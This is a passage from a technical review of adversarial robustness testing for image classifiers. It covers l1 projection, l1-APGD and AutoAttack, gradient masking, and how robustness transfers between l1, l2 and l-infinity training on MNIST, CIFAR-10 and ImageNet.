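Both SLIDE and the ℓ1 attack of Maini and colleagues projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the result to [0,1]. For an image with two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), and an ℓ1 radius of 0.4, a proposed change of (0.6, 0.3) is too large because its ℓ1 norm is 0.9. Projection subtracts the same amount from each entry, here 0.25, to bring the total down to 0.4, which leaves (0.35, 0.05). The first value would then be 1.25, so clipping reduces its change to 0.1.

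| | Change | Resulting values | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | (0.6, 0.3) | (1.5, 0.8) | 0.9 |
| After projection onto the ℓ1 ball | (0.35, 0.05) | (1.25, 0.55) | 0.4 |
| After clipping to [0,1] | (0.1, 0.05) | (1, 0.55) | 0.15 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.3) | (1, 0.8) | 0.4 |

The two-stage method wastes most of the budget. It cuts the change to the second value from 0.3 to 0.05 to make room for a change to the first value that the box constraint does not allow.

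The exact projection finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits at once. Write uᵢ for the proposed value and γᵢ for the room that xᵢ has before it hits 0 or 1 in the direction of the change. The new change to value i then has size

$$\max\big\{0,\ \min\{|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\big\}$$

The attacker uses λ = 0 if that keeps the total within the radius, and otherwise chooses the λ that makes the total equal to the radius. In the example, the room is (0.1, 0.5), and λ = 0 gives a total of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which equals the radius.

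Clipping first and then projecting gives the same answer here, but not in general. With a radius of 0.3, for example, the exact projection is (0.1, 0.2), whereas clipping first gives (0.05, 0.25), which is further from the proposed change.

Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage result is never further from the original image, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection, and under mild conditions it is strictly closer. In their simulations with random images, the gap was largest when a step changed fewer than 50 values. The two-stage result then fell well inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, so parts of the threat model were hard for it to reach. The exact projection needs only a sort, like the ordinary ℓ1 projection, so it takes about as much computation. Using it in place of the two-stage version made the older attacks slightly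 stronger.

The box also changes the best ℓ1 step. Without it, the attacker puts the whole budget into the pixel value with the largest gradient. With it, that value soon reaches 0 or 1, and the attacker moves to the value with the next largest gradient, continuing until the budget is used up. If an image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculated an average of 24.7. This partly justifies SLIDE's practice of changing many values together, which its designers had adopted for speed. But no fixed percentage of values can be right, because the ideal number depends on the image and the gradient.

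### ℓ1-APGD and ℓ1-AutoAttack

Changing only about 25 values per step would still be slow with a budget of 100 steps or fewer. Croce and Hein's own attack, ℓ1-APGD (Auto-PGD), therefore starts by changing many values per step and later changes fewer. It takes the same kind of step as SLIDE, uses the exact projection, and adjusts two settings as it runs.

The attack starts by changing a fifth of the values at each step, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular checkpoints (every four steps in a run of 100), it counts how many values the best perturbation so far changes and divides by 1.5 to get the number to change per step until the next checkpoint. If the best perturbation changes 300 values, for example, each of the next few steps changes 200. By the end of a run, the number averaged about twice the radius, close to what the theory predicts, although Croce and Hein did not force it towards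 any target.

The step length starts at the full radius, 12. If the number of values the perturbation changes has fallen by 5% or less since the last checkpoint, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the radius. If the number has fallen by more, the step length returns to 12 and the attack restarts from the best point so far. The attack shortens its steps because a perturbation that has stopped getting sparser is probably near a good solution, which long steps would overshoot.

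Another variant starts outside the permitted ball. It spends 30% of its steps in a ball of three times the radius, 30% in a ball of twice the radius and the last 40% in the permitted ball, projecting onto the smaller ball at each change of radius. The points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the permitted ball. These take many steps to find from inside that ball, but they are in the interior of a larger one.

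With 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy further than every competing attack on eleven of twelve CIFAR-10 models. It took 27 seconds for 1,000 images on a small network, compared with 25 for SLIDE, so tuning SLIDE by hand saves almost no time.

No single attack is best on every model, which is why testers use ensembles. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble that needs no tuning and serves as the standard test in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Croce and Hein built the ℓ1 version from four parts:

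- ℓ1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, with five runs of 100 steps.
- ℓ1-APGD on a loss that compares the correct class's score with that of a chosen wrong class, also with five runs of 100 steps. This loss is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so a model cannot escape it by being very confident.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
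- Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack worked badly in ℓ1, so Croce and Hein tripled the size of each proposed change and then applied the exact projection.

### How far published ℓ1 accuracies fell

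Croce and Hein ran ℓ1-AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 12. Five of the models they tested had published ℓ1 accuracies to compare with. Three of these, two from Maini and colleagues and one from Madaan and colleagues, were trained against all three norms. The other two, one from Xu and Yang and one from Kim and colleagues, were trained against ℓ∞.

| Model | Reported ℓ1 accuracy | ℓ1-AutoAttack (2021) | Fall in points |
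|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% | 3.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, trained on all perturbations | 54.0% | 46.8% | 7.2 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% | 6.5 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.6% | 52.0 |
| Kim and colleagues (retrained) | 81.2% | 15.1% | 66.1 |

The last row is the least certain. Kim and colleagues could not share their original model, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code and could not reproduce the original's clean accuracy. Still, the reported ℓ1 accuracy of 81.2% should have raised suspicion, because the model was trained only against ℓ∞ and the retrained version classified just 81.9% of unaltered images correctly.

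Accuracy fell less for the multi-norm models, but these drops matter more here because people had used the earlier numbers to compare training methods. Maini and colleagues had reported 47.0% union accuracy for MSD. If both tests used the same 1,000 images, the true figure is at most 46.5%, the model's new ℓ1 accuracy. Their ℓ1 test combined a PGD attack with two attacks designed for a limit on the number of pixels changed. One of these, the pointwise attack, was very weak on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's test, it left the model trained on all perturbations with 77.4% accuracy, while 100 steps of ℓ1-APGD left it with 50.4%.

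One model in the same test shows why the ensemble includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The model's defence, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradients erratic. Its clean accuracy was 79.4%. FAB, which relies on gradients, reduced this only to 78.6%, and the two versions of ℓ1-APGD reduced it to 32.2% and 33.4%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%, and the four attacks together to 16.9%.

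ℓ1-AutoAttack isn't infallible either. On a model that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD, it found 60.3% accuracy, while the combined results of five other attacks gave 59.7%. They put this down to the model having adapted slightly to the attack it saw in training. The gap is only six images in 1,000, but it is a reason to include at least one attack that the training did not use.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

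Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The design of Xiao's defence caused this. Ordinary adversarial training can also cause it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 and attacked it with ℓ1 perturbations of radius 10 and ℓ2 perturbations of radius 2. They ran gradient attacks and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted labels. A decision-based attack typically starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

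| Attack on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model | Type | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: SLIDE | gradient | 66.9% |
| ℓ1: pointwise attack | decision-based | 15.0% |
| ℓ2: PGD | gradient | 78.1% |
| ℓ2: boundary attack | decision-based | 14.0% |

A tester who used only gradient attacks would have concluded that ℓ∞ training gave good robustness in all three norms. Under the ℓ2 PGD attack, the network even looked more robust than one trained against ℓ2, which kept 74.7% accuracy. The ℓ2-trained network's robustness was real, since it kept 81.7% accuracy under the boundary attack.

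The cause is in the network's first layer. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1), so a network can defeat ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 by ignoring small differences from black. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer had learned to do this with threshold filters of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big)$$

When α = 0.6, roughly the value in one such network, the output stays at 0 as a black pixel is raised to 0.3, then increases to 0.42 for a white pixel.

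An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so the network is robust to that attacker. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can turn four white. Either can activate the filters, but a gradient attack can't find which pixels to change, because the filters' output is flat below the threshold and their gradient at every black pixel is zero. The loss stays constant until a pixel crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. A decision-based attack doesn't need the gradient, because it starts from an input that is already misclassified.

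Training against several norms with only gradient attacks doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and Boneh found the same threshold filters in networks trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The filters help against ℓ∞ but also keep the training attack from finding ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial examples, so the training loss falls without a matching gain in robustness. One such network had 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the boundary attack.

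Maini and colleagues saw this across a search over training settings on MNIST. Nearly all their networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks in the three norms. Once they added the pointwise attack, only about 10% of the networks trained on the worst of the three perturbations kept more than 40% accuracy.

MNIST is unusually prone to this because its pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and Boneh found the opposite ordering on CIFAR-10, where an ℓ∞-trained model kept 19.4% accuracy against the gradient-based SLIDE attack and 52.7% against the decision-based pointwise attack, at an ℓ1 radius of about 7.8. A decision-based attack therefore can't replace a gradient attack, and a careful test includes both.

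### What a weak attack does to ℓ1 training

Adversarial training uses an attack at every weight update, so a weak attack makes the trained model less robust as well as inflating its measured robustness. Maini et al. (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ1 PGD alone. It resisted that attack reasonably well, but it correctly classified only 7.9% of test images under the full set of ℓ1 attacks at a radius of 12. Their ℓ∞-trained model correctly classified 16.0% under the same attacks, so it was more robust to ℓ1 perturbations than the model trained on them.

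Croce and Hein reproduced the failure. They trained a model with ten steps of SLIDE, changing 1% of the values at each step, and tested it during training with SLIDE and with 100 steps of ℓ1-APGD. At first the model resisted both attacks. Around the 4,000th weight update, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD dropped to almost zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Researchers had already seen this problem, called catastrophic overfitting, in ℓ∞ training with one-step attacks, but here it happened with a ten-step attack.

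Croce and Hein's explanation is that SLIDE always changes about the same number of values, so the model can learn to resist perturbations of that kind and remain open to the rest of the ℓ1 ball. They call this a hypothesis and leave a fuller study to others. The remedies that have worked do fit it:

- Tramèr and Boneh had met the same problem in 2019. They chose the percentage at random for each attack, so that a step changed anywhere between 0.5% and 20% of the values, and doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20.
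- Croce and Hein found that changing 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the model's final robust accuracy was only around 50%.
- Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD, which varies the number of values by itself, also prevented the collapse. The resulting model had 87.1% clean accuracy and kept 59.7% under the combined results of several attacks.

That last model beat the best earlier one in the comparison by 7.9 points, although it was smaller and was trained with the same number of attack steps as the version that collapsed. In multi-norm training, the ℓ1 training attack therefore needs as much care as the test attack.

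### Attack ensembles since 2025

AutoAttack measures how many images survive at a given radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. These distances give the robust accuracy at every radius, because an image survives at radius ε if its distance is greater than ε.

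Scionis and colleagues started from a pool of seven attacks, including a minimum-norm version of APGD, and used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among them. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. In each round, the algorithm gives more queries to the attack with the largest improvement per query. They chose the allocation separately for each norm on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and tested it on 13 others with 1,000 images each. The table compares the largest version, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack at the usual radii.

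| Norm | Held-out models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For most models, AutoAttack's error at these radii seems to be small, and in ℓ∞ it is still the slightly stronger test. One exception is an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞, which kept 20.3% accuracy in ℓ2 at a radius of 3 under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the new ensemble. For a CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms, accuracy in ℓ1 was 41.3% under AutoAttack and 40.3% under the ensemble, and accuracy in ℓ2 was 58.9% under both. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack found the lower figure, 35.5% against 36.0%. Combining the two tests image by image gives the best estimate for this model.

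Scionis and colleagues also found that testing at a single radius can be misleading about which model is better. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the radius changed. For example, the same multi-norm model trails an ℓ∞-trained model 58.9% to 71.1% at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but overtakes it at larger radii.

A tester who has each image's smallest distance in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can also compute union accuracy for any three radii without running another attack, by counting the images whose three distances all exceed the corresponding radii. Scionis and colleagues don't pursue this, but it would make papers that use different radii much easier to compare.

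The main limitation is that all seven attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully test defences that obscure gradients. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network could therefore seem more robust on this test than it is, so a tester would still need a gradient-free attack.

### A testing procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first and suits a model that someone claims is robust in several norms.

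1. Fix the radii and choose at least 1,000 test images, the same ones for every norm. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone moves the result by about three points either way.
2. Run a short gradient attack in each norm, such as 100 steps of APGD. If the accuracy is already far below the claim, there is no need to go further, because more attacks can only lower it.
3. Run the full AutoAttack in each norm, using the ℓ1 version with the exact projection.
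4. Add a decision-based attack in ℓ1 and ℓ2, with about ten random restarts. Maini and colleagues recommend restarts because they found that these attacks succeed much more often with them.
5. If the model trained on an attack that is also in the ensemble, add an attack of a different kind.
6. Record the result for every image under every attack, and compute union accuracy from these records.
7. Repeat the strongest attacks at several radii, or use minimum-norm attacks to get the whole curve.

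If the defence includes an unusual component, such as random noise, a preprocessing step or a non-standard activation, a fixed ensemble of attacks may not be enough, and the tester should write an attack that accounts for it.

Step 6 matters even within one norm. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an MNIST network in ℓ1 with three methods, which left its accuracy at 72.1%, 70.0% and 69.6%. The attacks succeeded on partly different images, so the network classified only 62.6% of images correctly under all three.

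Several signs suggest that a reported robust accuracy is too high:

- The robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy.
- An attack without gradients does better than a gradient attack with a reasonable number of steps.
- The model does better in a norm it never trained on than a similar model trained on that norm.
- Accuracy under the training attack stays high while accuracy under any other attack drops suddenly during training.
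- The ℓ1 result changes by many points with the number of values per step, the number of steps or the number of restarts.
- Accuracy levels off above zero as the radius grows, although a large enough perturbation can turn any image into any other.
- The ℓ1 figure dates from before 2021, or rests on SLIDE or the pointwise attack alone.

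## How models trained against one norm fare under the others

A model trained against one norm usually has good accuracy under attacks in that norm, moderate accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, and little or none under attacks in the norm furthest from its training norm. These accuracies depend on the dataset and the perturbation radii, and the contrast is sharpest on MNIST.

### MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained the same small network three times, once against each norm, and tested each version in all three norms with gradient-based and decision-based attacks. The table gives their 2019 results on 1,000 test images.

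| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ (0.3) | ℓ2 (2) | ℓ1 (10) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ gave no protection against ℓ1 perturbations and hardly any against ℓ2. The ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks were fairly robust in each other's norm, but both failed completely under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is very large here. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 235 and an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, many times larger than any the other two networks were trained on.

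Croce and Hein got nearly the same results in 2022 with the full AutoAttack. Their ℓ∞-trained network had a robust accuracy of 90.0% against ℓ∞ perturbations, 8.4% against ℓ2 and 6.0% against ℓ1. Their ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks both had 0.0% against ℓ∞.

The weakness was known by 2019. Tramèr and Boneh credit Chen and co-authors with finding it in ℓ1, Li and co-authors in ℓ2, and Schott and co-authors in both, all on Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, its accuracy was no better than an undefended network's and sometimes worse, although gradient masking hid part of this from gradient attacks. Some researchers called this overfitting, which Tramèr and Boneh consider unfair because Mądry and colleagues had only set out to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

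Schott and co-authors also built a different kind of defence, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has one variational autoencoder per digit, a network that learns to generate images like those it trained on, and picks the digit whose autoencoder best accounts for the image. Croce and Hein describe ABS as robust to ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 attacks (ℓ0 counts how many pixels change), but note that a stronger attack later lowered the ℓ0 result. Tramèr and Boneh write that each of Schott's models had high robustness in either ℓ∞ or ℓ2, never in both. The two accounts are compatible if Croce and Hein are referring to the ABS models as a group. In that case ABS fits the pattern, which suggests that the conflict isn't peculiar to adversarial training. The method has not worked beyond MNIST.

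### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ1 perturbations helps against ℓ∞ much more than the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. Their ℓ∞-trained model had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. Their ℓ1-trained model had 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. An undefended model had 0.0% under both.

The ℓ1-trained model's advantage shrinks at the usual, larger radii. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10 against each norm, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The figures below, from 2022, are averages over several runs.

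| Network | Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ1 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 30.7% |

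(Another ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, which they used as a starting point for fine-tuning, had 48.1% in ℓ∞, 59.8% in ℓ2 and 7.7% in ℓ1.)

The ℓ1-trained models kept only 22.1% and 30.7% accuracy in ℓ∞, against 53.4% in the 2019 experiment. The doubled ℓ∞ radius is probably the main reason, though the networks and attacks differ too. As a rough comparison of the settings, the ℓ1 ball would have to be about 6 times larger to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball at Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 radii, 8 times at the usual ones and 24 times on MNIST. As this factor rises, the ℓ∞ accuracy of the ℓ1-trained models falls from 53.4% to 22.1% (or 30.7% for the larger network) to 0.0%.

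Percentages in different columns are not directly comparable, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is easier to resist than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. That is why the ℓ∞-trained models score higher in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. The fair comparison is within a column, where the model trained against that column's norm always scores highest, by at most 11 points in ℓ2 and by more than 50 in ℓ1.

For the ℓ∞-trained and ℓ1-trained models, union accuracy equals accuracy in the worst norm, so the images they classify correctly under that unfamiliar attack are also classified correctly under the other two. The ℓ2-trained models fail on partly different images in ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so their union accuracy is lower than their accuracy in either norm.

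Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks stayed low even in models with better ℓ∞ robustness. Croce and Hein tested five published ℓ∞-trained models, some with much larger networks and extra training data. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks ranged from 50.9% to 65.6%, but accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was only 5.0% to 10.8%, and the model with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy had 8.1%. The three published ℓ2-trained models they tested did better under ℓ1 attacks, with accuracies of 27.0%, 31.2% and 34.6%.

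The same grouping appears with attacks outside the ℓp family. Croce and Hein attacked the WideResNets by changing 18 pixels per image in any way. The ℓ1-trained model kept 40.9% accuracy, the ℓ2-trained one 13.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 7.3%. Under adversarially chosen snow, which covers much of the image, the ranking reversed, with accuracies of 20.6%, 22.1% and 35.9% for the same three models. Across eight such attacks, the models correctly classified 8.6%, 4.5% and 2.0% of images under every attack. ℓ1 training therefore seems to help against sparse changes in general, but none of the three models comes close to general robustness.

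### Why ℓ2 sits between the other two

Croce and Hein attribute the pattern to the perturbations that attacks find, which are very different for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, with ℓ2 in between. A linear classifier illustrates this, because the most each attacker can lower its score is proportional to the dual norm of the weights.

Two classifiers each have absolute weights that add up to 1. The first puts all its weight on one input value, and the second spreads it evenly over all 3,072.

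| Classifier | Sum of weights (ℓ∞ attacker) | Length of weights (ℓ2 attacker) | Largest weight (ℓ1 attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,072 weights of 1/3,072 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

Suppose two linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs have the same total absolute weight, but the first puts it all on one input and the second spreads it evenly. An ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget can shift both outputs equally. With a fixed budget in its own norm, an ℓ1 attacker can shift the first classifier's output 3,072 times as far as the second's, and an ℓ2 attacker 55 times as far. Training against ℓ∞ alone does not favor the second classifier, so it may produce a model with a few large weights that an ℓ1 attacker can exploit.

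Training against either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks also gives some ℓ2 robustness because, as in the derivation of the hull radius, the squared length of the weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. The limit on the ℓ2 attacker halves if ℓ∞ training cuts the sum to a quarter and leaves the largest weight unchanged, or if ℓ1 training cuts the largest weight to a quarter and leaves the sum unchanged. A small length also limits the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers, though only loosely, because the largest weight is at most the length and the sum is at most √d times the length. This fits the results for the ℓ2-trained models, which kept some robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. For neural networks, the argument is only a guide.

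### A wider test on ImageNet

Each of these experiments uses one radius per norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) also varies the radii. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at the full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, against five kinds of attack. These were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks; an attack that limits changes to the coefficients JPEG compression uses to store an image; and an elastic attack, which warps the image smoothly.

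The study used 32 attacks, with six or seven strengths of each kind, each strength double the last. The strengths ran from 1/255 to 32/255 in ℓ∞, from about 0.6 to 19 in ℓ2 and from 37.5 to 2,400 in ℓ1. The researchers trained one model against each attack, drawing the perturbation size at random up to the maximum, and tested every model against every attack. Attacks ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, except for the elastic attack, which ran for 30 and 100.

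Kang and colleagues drew three main conclusions:

- The range of radii matters. At the bottom of the range, training should barely lower clean accuracy, and at the top the attack should still do serious damage to models trained against it, or confuse people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they had in the full test.
- More robustness to one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to others. Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks and lowered it under all the other kinds.
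- Training against ℓ2 may be a better default than training against ℓ∞. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under everything else. This held at every strength where ℓ∞ training helped. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single model trained at the largest ℓ2 radius did as well as or better than ℓ∞ training with the best radius picked for each attack.

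Two features of the design inflate the absolute accuracies. The attacks were targeted, so each had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. The ℓ1 results are the least reliable part of the study because the ℓ1 attack used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which moves towards one corner of the ball at each step. Tramèr and Boneh found it much weaker than their own SLIDE attack on undefended models.

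Later tests with stronger attacks gave some support to the case for ℓ2 training. In 2022 Croce and Hein tested published models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. The first two rows are ResNet-50s from the same source, and the last two are vision transformers, a newer architecture.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
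| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| DeiT-S, trained against ℓ∞ | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| XCiT-S, trained against ℓ∞ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |

Of the two ResNets, the one trained against ℓ2 had 4.8 points lower ℓ∞ accuracy and 4.2 points lower clean accuracy than the other, but its accuracy was 22.8 points higher under ℓ2 and 14.0 points higher under ℓ1. The transformers weaken the argument for ℓ2 training, since they had good ℓ2 accuracy after training only against ℓ∞, though their ℓ1 accuracy was still close to zero.

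The result doesn't fully carry over to CIFAR-10 either. Training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 16 to 21 points, a substantial loss, although it raised union accuracy from 6.3% to 20.9% on the smaller network and from 9.1% to 31.3% on the larger. A radius of 0.5 may be too small to match an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ImageNet ResNet was trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, larger than the radius of 2 at which Croce and Hein tested it.

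### Where the adversarial examples lie

A simple explanation for poor transfer is that training against one norm ball never includes the perturbations that attackers find in another. Croce and Hein's 2019 overlap measurements on undefended CIFAR-10 models support this explanation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, made the same kind of measurement for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and included adversarially trained models. They used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.031 for ℓ∞ and 0.83 for ℓ2, which give the two balls equal volume. They counted every perturbation PGD produced, whether or not it fooled the model.

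None of the ℓ2 perturbations fell inside the ℓ∞ ball. Against an undefended model, the largest change to any one value averaged 0.075, more than twice the ℓ∞ radius. Against an ℓ∞-trained model it averaged 0.2, so the attack had moved to larger changes on fewer values, where training had offered no protection. The ℓ∞ perturbations were all outside the ℓ2 ball. Their average ℓ2 norm was 1.4 against an undefended model and 1.64 against an ℓ2-trained one, close to the 1.72 of a perturbation that changes every value by the full 0.031. (The paper's table swaps two row labels here, but these averages agree with its text.)

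However, both adversarially trained models in the same experiment resisted many perturbations that lay outside their training balls. The ℓ∞-trained model kept 43% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD and 37% under ℓ2 PGD, and the ℓ2-trained model kept 52% under ℓ2 and 37% under ℓ∞. The undefended model had 0% accuracy under either attack. The overlap measurements show that training against one norm does not guarantee robustness to the other, but Araujo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that existing defences protect only against the norm they trained on.

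A second attack, Carlini–Wagner, gave less extreme results. It looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the model. Against the undefended model, 70% of its perturbations lay in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. After ℓ∞ training, 29% did, and the other 71% lay outside the ℓ∞ ball. This is good evidence that training against one norm pushes the nearest adversarial examples into the part of the other ball that the training doesn't cover.

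The accuracies from this attack are harder to trust. Araujo and colleagues report 0% for every adversarially trained model, including the ℓ2-trained one that kept 52% under ℓ2 PGD. The attack has no fixed radius, so the zeros probably come from counting perturbations larger than 0.83 as successes.

### The volume argument

Araujo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little overlap. They prove that if an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball have the same volume, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as the dimension grows.

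To see why, set the ℓ∞ radius to 1 and pick a random point in the ball:

1. Each coordinate is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so its square averages 1/3.
2. With d coordinates, the squared length of the point is therefore close to d/3, and the relative variation around this value shrinks as d grows.
3. The ℓ2 ball of the same volume has a squared radius of about 2d/(πe), or 0.234d.
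4. The point lies inside the ℓ2 ball only if its squared length is about 30% below average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent numbers strays from its average, makes the probability exponentially small in d.

For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the probability is below 10⁻²⁵. Araujo and colleagues report 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, partly because their proof uses 2/3 instead of 1/3 for the average square, but the conclusion is the same. Drawings are misleading here, because a square and a circle of equal area can share about 91% of that area.

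The theorem applies to adversarial examples only if they are spread uniformly through the ball, an assumption that Araujo and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers don't pick points uniformly, and this matters a lot for ℓ1. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, more than a third of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, because a typical point in the ℓ1 ball spreads its total change of 12 thinly over all 3,072 values. If ℓ1 adversarial examples were uniformly distributed, ℓ∞ training would cover more than a third of them. In practice, ℓ1 attacks make sparse changes, which lie outside the ℓ∞ ball however much volume the two balls share.

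With the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 instead of the equal-volume radius of 0.83, about a fifth of the ℓ2 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Volume therefore predicts transfer poorly. An attack's direction, which depends on the norm and on the features the model relies on, matters much more.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the figures above date from 2019 to 2022, and ℓ∞ training has improved since. *Auto-ART*, the 2026 preprint that reported the mean drop of 23.5 points from ℓ∞ to worst-norm accuracy, provides a more recent test of ten models trained against ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Their published accuracies at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 71.07%.

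*Auto-ART* uses only one ℓ1 attack, EAD, an older optimisation attack, and none of the ensemble that has been standard since 2021. Abhijit Talluri, its only author, lists four ℓ1 radii from 1 to 10 and five ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 2, but doesn't state which of them produced the 23.5-point figure. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2. The worst case is the lowest of the separate accuracies, so union accuracy could be lower still.

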